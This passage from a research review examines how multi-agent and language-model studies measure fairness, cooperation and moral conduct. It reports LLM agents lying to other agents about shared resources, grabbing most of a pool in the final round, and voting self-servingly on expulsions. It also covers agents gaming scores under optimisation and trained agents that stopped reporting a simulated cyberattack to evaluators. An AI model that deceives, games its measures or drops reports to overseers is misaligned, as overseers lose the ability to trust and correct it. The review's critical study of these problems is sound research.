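Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting other numbers alongside the measure, which would expose the problem. Here, 100% of agents are outside the tolerance and the total excess is 64, whereas both numbers are 0 when everyone has 20. But these numbers don't show who gained. If the next episode ends with 0, 40, 0 and 40, every agent again has an excess of 16, so a reader can't tell whether the agents are taking turns or the same two always lose. The separate values mentioned earlier, for agents above and below the mean, would show this.

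One of the paper's propositions contains a second formula, which counts only agents above the mean. With the same tolerance, this formula gives the first and third agents an excess of 16 and the others 0, and the measure is 16 instead of 0. Anyone who uses the measure should say which formula they chose.

This measure needs a chance baseline too. In the server experiment described earlier, random play scored 0.06, the second-best result of eleven methods, while independent learners scored 20. The random agents used the server so little that there was hardly any excess to reallocate.

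### Giving reasons for the choice

Disagreements about the period would be easier to settle if researchers explained why they chose it. A good reason would usually be how long an agent can go without the resource. In the energy simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for example, a weekly total could hide a night without power. If there is no obvious choice, researchers can report results for several periods. If one group comes out ahead in all of them, its lead doesn't depend on which of those periods the reader prefers.

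The choice of comparison group should also be justified. In the hospital, it makes sense to compare impaired patients with others because their impairment shouldn't mean worse care. If urgent patients should go first, it also makes sense to compare them only with patients at the same priority level, unless the hospital tends to underestimate how urgent impaired patients' needs are.

Finally, the baseline should use the same game, number of agents and period as the score. The fair draw at the start of this section has an equality score of 0.59 after four rounds and 0.96 after 400. A trained group that scores 0.9 is therefore well above chance after four rounds but below it after 400.

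## Whether outcomes reveal how the agents behaved

Two groups can have identical returns, for every agent and over every period, and still have behaved differently. Suppose two groups of five agents each fish a lake for a year. Every agent catches 10 tons a month, and both lakes are full at the end. In one group everyone kept an agreement to hold back, while in the other, one agent frightened the rest into holding back by lying about how many fish were left. The total, the equality score and the survival time are the same for both groups, and people disagree about whether these scores leave out anything important. An early example of the problem is the orchard where total reward recovered because agents were removing one another, which the peace score helped to explain.

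### The case for each side

Consequentialists hold that acts are right or wrong only because of their effects. John Stuart Mill, who defended a version of this view in *Utilitarianism* (1861), wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if they only hope to be paid. He thought the motive affects how we should judge the rescuer, but doesn't change whether the act was right. He also thought lying was nearly always wrong, because every lie makes people a little less able to rely on what others tell them, and much of human welfare depends on that trust. If he is right, a group of liars should eventually have worse outcomes than an honest group. Anyone who objects to a lie that never makes anybody worse off needs to explain who has grounds to complain.

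People who believe in rights or duties reply that lies and threats take a decision away from the person who is deceived or threatened. In an example from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. Even if the lender happens to come out ahead, the lender can't have agreed to this arrangement, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

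W. D. Ross made a similar point about promises in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thought the extra unit didn't make it right to break the promise, although a much larger gain might.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that we can't judge the justice of a distribution by looking only at who has what. When a prisoner has less than other people, for example, we want to know what the prisoner did. He also treated rights as limits on how we may pursue our goals, so it would be wrong to coerce one person even to prevent more coercion of others. He admitted that this can look irrational, but answered that each person has only one life, so benefits to others don't make up for what the victim loses.

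These arguments are about people, and it is unclear whether one program can wrong another by deceiving it. They apply more easily when agents act for people, since misleading a household's agent can harm the household. Consequentialists also have a practical reason to record agents' conduct, because it may help predict what the agents will do in untested settings.

### What counts as survival

Even a measure like survival can leave out much of how the agents behaved. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* uses a version of the fishing game called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that falls short and has no savings to cover the gap starves and leaves the game. The study uses eight models and, in each setting, compares 40 runs in which the agents can pass laws, written as short computer programs,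 with 40 in which they can't.

Its main measure is the share of runs that last all twelve rounds without anybody starving. A group that expels a member can still count as successful. When the lake could supply 50 units per round and the group needed only 35, the share was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75% with it. The difference may be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21). The averages for each model imply that at least 29 of the 30 successful groups with lawmaking still had all five members at the end, so "survival of the whole group" describes these runs almost literally.

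When the lake's capacity fell until it could supply only 28 units per round, the advantage disappeared. No group without laws succeeded, and only one of the 40 groups with laws did. That group voted 3–2 to expel four of its five members, including the author of the law. All three members who voted in favour were among those expelled. A comment in the program described a fair lottery, but the code kept whoever had been in the game for the shortest time. All five had joined at the start, so it probably kept the first agent on the list. By the main measure, this run was as successful as one in which all five agents lived.

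Two changes to this harsh setting each raised the success rate to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs). One let the models reason at length before proposing laws and voting, and the other gave the group 100 units of shared savings at the start. All 11 successful groups that reasoned at length had expelled members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with savings kept everyone by passing laws that distributed the savings.

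A consequentialist can fairly reply that this is a fault in one outcome measure. Counting the remaining members would have revealed the difference, since groups that lasted twelve rounds had an average of 2.2 members with extended reasoning and 4.3 with savings. But the voting record, unlike this count, distinguishes members who starved from those who volunteered to leave or were voted out. It also shows that in the harsh setting without extended reasoning or savings, groups mostly failed because they rejected expulsion, not because nobody had thought of it. Agents there proposed 118 laws whose previews named the members to be expelled, and only two passed. Members voted for these laws 6% of the time when they would be expelled and 18% of the time when they would be spared.

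### A king who can take what is left

In most runs in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), bad conduct did show up in the outcomes. Three "peasants" each take up to $30 from a shared pool of $120. A "king" then sees what they took and can take any amount of the rest. The pool regrows as in the fishing game, up to $120, but collapses if less than $12 remains. The game lasts at most twelve rounds. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it took plus a quarter of what is left in the pool.

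Borah ran each of eleven models five times. On average, groups with a king were 73% less likely than groups of four equals to last all twelve rounds. Across six of the models, the more the leader took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.93). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since taking money out of the pool empties it.

GPT-4o's kings took little until the last round and then took most of what was left. In one run, the king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12. GPT-4o still looks like an exception when judged by outcomes, because all five of its groups lasted twelve rounds, with an average equality score of 0.96. Taking so much in the last round hardly affects the equality score. Suppose that each peasant takes $12 in every round, and the king takes $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and $72 in the last. By taking $72 instead of $15 in the last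 round, the king earns 4.75 more and each peasant earns 14.25 less. Over the whole run, the equality score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, because most of the agents' earnings came from their equal shares of the pool in earlier rounds.

A rule can also make an agent look restrained. Borah tested a "boss" who moves last like the king but can take at most $30. With GPT-5, all five groups led by a boss lasted twelve rounds and harvested the full sustainable amount. Yet the boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in every round, about $30 per round compared with about $9 for each worker. When GPT-5 played a king with no limit, the groups lasted less than four rounds on average. The limit had preserved the pool, so the boss's good results don't show that it would hold back without one.

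In another version, the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and can lie about it. Kings from six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and for five of the models the figure was usually too low. Outcomes barely reflected the lying. Average survival was 3.8 rounds, compared with 4.5 when kings couldn't mislead anyone, but that difference could easily be chance. The differences in total payoff and efficiency weren't significant either. The equality score fell by about 0.10, but a reader couldn't tell from that score alone that the kings had lied.

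The model o3 is harder to judge. Its kings gave false figures in 39 of 43 rounds, and those figures were off by $44 on average. But they took only about 21% of what the peasants left, compared with 42% when they had no power to mislead, and their groups had the highest equality score of the six models, 0.95. Perhaps these kings were hiding money to protect the pool. If so, a consequentialist might approve of the lies, while Kant would object that the peasants never had the chance to decide for themselves.

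### More lies and better outcomes

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), groups with permission to lie did better than groups without it. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini each build industry or weapons, and can attack neighbours to take their industry. Polluting industry and weapons use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. Each turn, agents announce whom they plan to attack next, if anyone. An announcement counts as a lie if the agent then does something else.

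In some groups, the prompt told agents that they could lie. In some, agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been.

| | Prompt doesn't permit lying | Prompt permits lying |
|---|---|---|
| False announcements | 44% | 65% |
| Biosphere left, without reputations | 40% | 46% |
| Biosphere left, with reputations | 54% | 61% |
| Agents surviving, without reputations | 26% | 40% |
| Agents surviving, with reputations | 32% | 47% |
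| Attacks per run | 312–321 | 344–345 |

Someone who saw only the biosphere and the survival rates would recommend allowing agents to lie. The record of announcements shows that the groups allowed to lie also misled one another more and fought more. It doesn't show that lying caused the better outcomes, because permission to lie changed the prompt, which may have affected other decisions too. Bhandary and colleagues also tested only one model.

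The lie rate is itself a doubtful measure of conduct. An agent counts as a liar if it sincerely announces an attack and then changes its mind, or if it switches targets because the first has become too strong. An agent that announces an attack and carries it out counts as honest, even though it harms its victim. The clearest betrayals, in which an agent announced peace and then attacked, made up at most about 2% of announcements. Most of the increase in lying came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%. Researchers could separate lies from changes of plan by privately asking each agent what it intends when it makes its announcement.

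Outcomes can also fail to show good intentions. The prompt falsely told agents that they could rebuild the biosphere. An agent that spent its turns trying would have left no more biosphere than one that did nothing with the same blocks.

### Scoring cooperation as morality

A more direct approach is to score agents' moral behaviour. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, did this with nine language models in a simulation called MoralSim. Each model played repeated two-player games against an opponent that always cooperated or always defected. In one game, players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and in the other, they choose how much money to contribute to a common pool.

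Both games come in a neutral version and three versions with a moral story. In one story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival companies can protect or violate users' privacy. In the third, rival companies can make a cleaning product safe or harmful to the environment. In half of the set-ups, a player goes bankrupt if its earnings for the month fall below 20. Backmann and colleagues ran each model 160 times in total.

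The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates, or the average share of its money that it contributes. The payoff score is 100% if the model earned as much as it could have, given what its opponent did, and 0% if it earned as little as it could have. The table gives averages for some of the models in the three moral stories.

| Model | Morality score | Payoff score |
|---|---|---|
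| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 92% |

The morality and payoff scores add up to almost exactly 100% in every row because of how the researchers defined them. In these games, a player almost always earns the least by cooperating fully and the most by not cooperating at all. Reporting both scores therefore gives almost no more information than reporting one.

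The morality score adds something to the group measures from earlier sections. In the common-pool version of the contract story, the partners pool the earnings they report and split the total equally. In an example from the study's prompts, John has earned 93 and Kate 78.

| What they report | John ends with | Kate ends with | Total | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report everything | 85.5 | 85.5 | 171 | 1 |
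| Both report nothing | 93 | 78 | 171 | 0.96 |
| Only John reports his earnings | 46.5 | 124.5 | 171 | 0.77 |

The total is always 171 because pooling only moves money between the partners. Two partners who both break their contract look almost as good as two honest ones, and only what they reported distinguishes them. The common-pool versions of the other two stories use the same arithmetic, so the players' total stays the same whatever they contribute. The people harmed in those stories are users and the public, who have no returns in the game. A consequentialist would say that the researchers should measure those harms too, which seems right, but doing so wouldn't help detect the broken contract.

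The morality score also counts cooperation as ethical in every case. Suppose John's partner cheats every month. Some people would say that John must still report his earnings, and others that the contract no longer binds him. The score is defined so that only reporting counts as ethical. Because half of the opponents cooperate and half defect, an agent that treats its opponents as they treat it scores about 50%, the same as an agent that tosses a coin. Backmann and colleagues also measure how closely each model follows its opponent's last move, which partly separates the two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this figure was 76%, the highest of the nine models. Cooperation can also harm others, as when two companies agree to fix prices at their customers' expense.

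### How much the wording matters

An agent's score for conduct may depend as much on the prompt as on the agent. GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral versions of MoralSim and 68% of the time in the moral stories. Among the moral stories, most models cooperated most when they played partners with a contract and least when they played rivals handling users' data.

Rewording a prompt without changing the story made much less difference. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their set-ups for two models, the morality score changed by 1.8 percentage points on average. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models and got nearly the same results. In the king's role, GPT-4o-mini took 98% of the remaining pool under the neutral label and 96% under the original, so the word "king" alone doesn't explain why it took so much.

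Telling agents what to care about had a far larger effect. In a separate test in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, models voted on a law that would expel one named agent from a lake that couldn't feed everyone. They accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time. Adding a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The models reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they saw, so asking for their moral views would not have revealed the difference.

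The same model can look very different in two studies. GPT-4o-mini had the highest morality score of the nine models in MoralSim. In the other study, where it played a king, it took nearly everything the peasants left, and its groups collapsed after a single round. The studies use different games and prompts, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat a morality score as a stable trait.

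### Restraint, self-interest and incompetence

An agent that takes little may care about the others, but it may also be protecting its own future income or playing badly. In GovSim-SelfGovern's abundant setting without laws, groups of Mistral Large 3 agents lasted all twelve rounds in every run and never took more than the lake could replace. They did well by those measures, but 17 of the 25 agents starved. The lake was full at the start of each round, so these agents must have chosen to catch less than the 7 units they needed. Their restraint didn't benefit anyone, so it's hard to see it as consideration.

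Researchers can separate these explanations by first changing what an agent stands to lose while keeping the effect on the others the same, and then removing that effect as well. The table gives the behaviour each explanation predicts.

| Why the agent takes little | Taking more hurts the others now and the agent later | Taking more hurts only the others | Taking more hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
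| It cares about the others | holds back | holds back | takes more |
| It cares about its own future | holds back | takes more | takes more |
| It plays badly or out of habit | holds back | holds back | holds back |

An experiment with only the first column can't distinguish the three. Most fishing games are like this until the last round.

The last round of Borah's game is close to the second column, because the peasants still lose money if the king takes more, but the king no longer has any future income to protect. In that round, GPT-4o's king took far more and explained that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Its earlier restraint therefore looks more like concern for its own future than for the peasants. Its explanations alone would have suggested otherwise, since two people classified a sample of ten that GPT-4o gave as king and judged 90% of them to show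 concern for the group.

Testing an agent's skills separately helps rule out incompetence. Borah asked six models to choose a sustainable amount for pools of different sizes, with 50 questions each. GPT-4o-mini got every answer right, so it could do the arithmetic that its kings ignored. A skill test is less useful for identifying restraint, because an agent that knows how to take more may not notice that it can.

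In MoralSim, some of GPT-4o-mini's cooperation looks like poor play. In the neutral games with a risk of bankruptcy, it stayed above the threshold in only 86% of the rounds in which it could have fallen below, the lowest figure of the nine models, while several others scored 100%. The neutral games give no ethical reason to accept bankruptcy, so a model that understood them would probably have avoided it more often.

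Another useful test keeps the kind of harm fixed and changes who suffers it. Agents in GovSim-SelfGovern usually wrote expulsion laws without naming anyone, and learned whom a law would expel only when the simulation tested it before the vote. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own laws 85% of the time when they would expel another agent, but only 3% of the time when they would expel Qwen itself. The group loses a member in either case, so concern for the group can't explain the difference.

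## What happens when agents are trained or selected on the measure

A score that describes a group of agents well may stop doing so once researchers use it to choose or train them. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy, and wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

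The popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong. If the only practical way to raise a score is to do what the researchers want, optimising it is harmless and probably useful. Whether this holds depends on the measure, the game and what the agents can learn, so people disagree about how far to trust a group's score after optimisation.

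### Choosing by the score and training on it

The milder kind of optimisation is selection, in which researchers train many groups and keep the one with the best score. Suppose each of ten methods earns 1,000 apples on average, with a standard deviation of 200 between runs. If the researchers run each method once and report the best result, that result will average about 1,300 apples. The winning method would average about 1,000 if they trained it again.

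Selection also favours runs that score well for a bad reason. In Harvest, for example, choosing the run with the highest total reward would tend to favour one in which an agent never learned to eat. Training again with the same method would expose the problem if the failure happened by chance, but not if the method regularly produced such an agent, because the new runs would score just as well.

Selection can only pick from behaviour that happened anyway, whereas training on the score moves the agents towards whatever raises it, including behaviour that nobody thought of. Agents trained on the sustainability score could learn to wait and then strip the orchard just before the episode ends, and those trained on the equality score could learn to knock out the richest agent.

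### Agents that dislike inequality

Training agents to care about the distribution can also work, at least in part. The best-known example is inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues gave to learning agents in 2018. They started from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 for people in laboratory games:

uᵢ = Rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0)

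Here agent i tries to maximise uᵢ, and both sums run over all other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for receiving less reward than others, and β sets the penalty for receiving more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt, and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

In outcome B, where the returns are 50, 40, 30 and 0, agent 3 is behind two agents by 20 and 10 and ahead of one by 30. Both sums are 30, or an average of 10 per other agent. With these weights, agent 3's reward after the penalties is 30 − 50 − 0.5 = −20.5.

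Agents in the games earn rewards at different moments, so one could look richer than its neighbour just because it ate one step earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time, and apply the penalties at every step. Because the penalties add up, a weight as small as 0.05 can matter. If 97% of a running total carries over to the next step, an agent that gets one apple ahead of everyone incurs penalties of about 1.7 in total if nobody catches up, more than the reward for the apple.

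Guilt and envy had different effects when tested separately in groups of five agents. In Clean Up, when all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned the river, and the group's total reward was much higher than with selfish agents. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free rider doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining agents that took too much.

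The penalties seem to work partly as an early warning. Overharvesting brings reward immediately and does its damage later, so agents that learn by trial and error have trouble connecting the damage to its cause. A penalty for getting ahead arrives straight away. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

These gains had drawbacks. Groups with envious agents in Harvest lost a huge amount of reward to fines. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so cooperation in Clean Up required most of the group to have the guilt penalty.

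Envy can also be destructive, as a simpler game shows. One agent's room has twice as many apples as another's, and the agent with fewer can press a button that destroys any apples the other hasn't yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples, while selfish agents had no reason to press it and didn't. This is the levelling down that Parfit objected to, and it would raise the equality score.

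The inequity-aversion penalties use the same gaps between agents as the Gini coefficient, so training with them directly encourages equal returns. Equal returns are therefore weak evidence that these agents share the work. The amount each agent cleans is better evidence, because the penalties don't include it. For instance, the pairs that Wei and colleagues trained with inequity aversion shared the reward far more evenly than the cleaning.

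### Selecting twice from the same experiments

Inequity-averse agents need to see one another's rewards, which they could rarely do outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to what it sees the others do. If eating an apple has given it a reward of 1, it estimates that another agent also receives 1 for eating an apple.

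Their study also tests selection carefully. Every method has settings, such as how heavily an agent weighs the others' rewards, and the researchers tried 108 candidates in Clean Up with five agents. They trained each candidate with three random seeds, the numbers a program uses to generate chance events. To avoid rewarding one lucky run, they scored each candidate by its average minus its standard deviation across the three runs.

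They made this selection once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. They then trained each chosen setting from scratch on eight new seeds and didn't revise their choices afterwards. The table gives results on the new seeds for four methods. "Benevolent" agents learn partly from how well the others are doing on average. The researchers add 1 to each return when computing Nash welfare, so a group can still score above zero when an agent's return is zero.

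| How the agents learned | Total apples | Poorest agent | Nash welfare | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, saw others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 96% |
| Benevolent, estimated them | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 89% |
| Inequity-averse, saw others' rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 | at least 71% |
| Inequity-averse, estimated them | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 51% |

All four methods improved on selfish agents, which gathered only 248 apples. The setting in the first row gathered the most apples of those selected by collective return. Its groups split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did nearly all the cleaning.

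The groups in the last row gathered about 12% less, and each agent got roughly a fifth of the apples. The two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, not far above the 40% of an equal split. The difference in total may be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap (1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93), but the difference in Nash welfare is far too large for that. The cleaning figures are the most convincing evidence of sharing, because the researchers used neither training penalties nor selection to equalise cleaning.

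The inequity-averse agents in the last row did better than the agents that saw rewards, even though they only estimated them. They had the advantage of also estimating what the others were about to earn. Without this look-ahead, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled the total. Mohamed and colleagues think that agents without it stop eating when the penalty for being ahead is strong, which would explain why selection settled on a weak penalty for the agents that saw rewards.

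The 108 candidates also show how a measure can fail under selection. Among settings where agents gathered up to about 1,000 apples, a higher total mostly came with higher Nash welfare, because the main alternative to a higher total was that nobody ate. Above that level, the settings split into two groups. Both measures kept rising in one group, but in the other the total rose while some agents got very little. A researcher who checked only the lower range would conclude that total reward was a good guide to welfare, but selecting for high total reward picks settings from the upper range, where it is a less reliable guide.

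Sharing reduced the total harvest much more in larger groups. With seven agents, the most productive learner gathered 2,609 apples but left two agents with none. An inequity-averse learner gave its poorest agent 116 apples but gathered only 1,069 in total. Selecting by Nash welfare across all the methods led to a benevolent learner that gathered 1,953. But a high Nash welfare doesn't guarantee that agents share the work, since this learner's two poorest agents did 86% of the cleaning and got 5% of the apples.

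Luck also affected which settings were selected. For one method, agents using the setting selected by Nash welfare gathered 1,710 apples on the new seeds, more than any other group in the table, but their Nash welfare was 61 and the poorest agent got nothing. Agents using the setting selected by collective return gathered 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. Each setting did better than the other on the measure that the researchers had not used to select it, although the intervals are wide.

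A more extreme case comes from Commons Harvest, where agents can fine one another 50. The researchers selected a setting for one benevolent learner by its collective return, and it averaged −1,604 on the new seeds. Seven runs near 400 and one near −15,600 would produce the reported interval of ±4,721. The three tuning seeds evidently hadn't included a run that bad.

### A control that ignores the other agents

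Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents whose extra reward depends only on their own recent rewards. These agents use no information about how the others are doing, so the researchers can check whether a good result requires concern for others. The table gives some results for seven agents in Commons Harvest.

| How the agents learned | Total reward | Poorest agent | Nash welfare | Average step at which agents ate |
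|---|---|---|---|---|
| From their own reward | 211 | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| Benevolent, saw others' rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 6 | 195 |
| Benevolent, estimated them | 416 | 8.5 | 36 | 195 |
| Control | 302 | 31 | 42 | 108 |

The control had the highest Nash welfare and the highest return for the poorest agent of all the methods in this game. Its lead in Nash welfare over the benevolent agents that estimated rewards may be chance (42.0 ± 6.9 against 35.9 ± 3.9). But the control agents had no concern for others and did about as well or better on this measure, so the rise from 30 to 36 is weak evidence that benevolence helped. Without the control, a reader would probably have attributed that rise to benevolence. The researchers don't explain why the control did well. Part of the reason may be that rescaling an agent's reward can change how fast a neural network learns.

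The other columns are better evidence that benevolence mattered, since those agents gathered more in total than the control and ate later in the episode. Even there, the intervals for the control and the agents that estimated rewards overlap slightly. The agents that saw rewards gathered the most in this table, but one of them took about 560 of the total of 657.

Selecting by Nash welfare backfired in this game. For three of the methods, it picked settings whose agents gathered between 209 and 214 apples, about the same as selfish agents. These groups scored well because their members had equally little. Inequity aversion with visible rewards, the 2018 method, did worst, with an average total of −1,935. Its agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another.

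In a third game, Escape Room, sharing an unrewarding job more clearly reduced the total reward. Three of the five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17, and in groups that reached it, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then reduced the rewards of agents that had earned more than the others in past episodes. With one of their inequity-averse learners, the worst-off agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1, but the total fell to about 13. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so the wrong number of agents often pulled the lever.

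### Training a language model on the group's reward

The studies described so far tested agents in the same game they were trained on. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on a group's total reward and then tested it in games it had not trained on. Copies of the model act as a CEO and up to eight specialists, who exchange messages and divide up tasks such as writing software or proving theorems. The researchers add up the whole team's reward and give every agent's actions the same credit, whoever did the work.

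This training succeeded by the usual standard. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On the training tasks, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%.

The results were less encouraging in a public-goods game, where each agent decides how much of its endowment to contribute to the group.

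| Training step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 49% | 81% | 31% | 51% |

Contributions stayed between 31% and 47% through step 180 of training and between 50% and 53% from step 186. The agents started generously at every stage, but from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

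Cooperation also declined in a stag hunt, where eight agents each choose between a safe reward and a larger one that requires six of them to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. But in a fishing game where agents were told the sustainable catch, they kept close to it at every stage and the stock never collapsed. In another game, agents spent far fewer tokens harming a rival team, and mostly kept them or gave them to their own team.

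These results show that a model can get better at earning a group reward without becoming steadily more cooperative when each agent has its own payoff. This is not very surprising, because all the agents received the same credit during training, so the model was never trained on conflicts between an agent's own reward and the group's. Hughes and colleagues warned in 2018 that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to their partners, and that this may not carry over to games that mix cooperation and competition.

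The results don't show that training on a group's total makes agents selfish. Contributions were about the same at step 200 as at step 50 (p = 0.63). No tests are reported before step 50, so we can't compare these contributions with the model's behaviour before this training. In the stag hunt, selfish language in the agents' reasoning did not increase, and they mostly cited the safety of the guaranteed reward.

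Zarov and colleagues also did not train a comparable model as a single agent, so we can't tell whether the group reward caused the changes. Other parts of the training could have caused them. The mix of tasks changed over time, and for some long tasks the researchers used a training objective meant to make agents more risk-averse. This objective could have contributed to the caution in the stag hunt, but nobody has tested this.

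Behaviour that the reward leaves out can change during training. In a simulated cyberattack, the agents always refused to take part, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the attack to the evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero at step 186 and stayed there. In a test with a falsified safety report, the reporting rate fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents reported less because training never rewarded reporting, but they haven't tested this explanation.

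### Safeguards and what they cost

One safeguard is to measure something that was not used in training or selection, as was done with the share of cleaning in Clean Up. This requires detailed records of what agents do, and it works only if nobody optimises the new measure. For example, agents trained to use the cleaning action equally often could learn to fire the cleaning beam at clean water.

Retraining each selected setting on new seeds helps guard against choosing one that scored well by luck. This adds only eight training runs per selected setting, compared with the 324 runs needed to train 108 candidates on three seeds each. But new seeds don't expose a flaw that appears in every run, such as the split into eaters and cleaners. Eight runs can also miss a rare disaster, since one that happens in one run out of twenty would be absent from all eight about two thirds of the time.

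Testing agents with unfamiliar partners, as Melting Pot does, can reveal other weaknesses. Such tests would be especially useful for inequity-averse agents, since Hughes and colleagues found the guilty ones easy to exploit. Mohamed and colleagues tested their groups only with the partners they had trained with, so we don't know whether a selfish agent could disrupt the fair group in Clean Up. Researchers have to build or train the new partners, and the result depends on which ones they choose.

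Methods can also fail when the conditions change. When each agent in Clean Up could see only the 15 by 15 squares around it, the method that had shared best earned nothing, even after the researchers retuned it. Agents with memory recovered to only about 400 apples.

Controls without social motives are the most direct check on claims about concern for others. Researchers have to tune a control as thoroughly as the method they are testing, or it will look worse than it should. For large language models, this can take too much computing power. Zarov and colleagues say they didn't have enough to train the single-agent model that would have made their results easier to interpret.

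Reporting each agent's return takes little computing time, but it takes up space and can mislead when researchers average over seeds. Mohamed and colleagues rank the agents from richest to poorest within each run, then average each rank over the eight runs. Even if all five agents had the same expected return, some agent would still come last in each run by chance. With a standard deviation of 20 between agents, the "poorest" agent would appear to earn about 23 less than the average. To avoid this, researchers can identify the poorest agent in one set of episodes and report its return in another.
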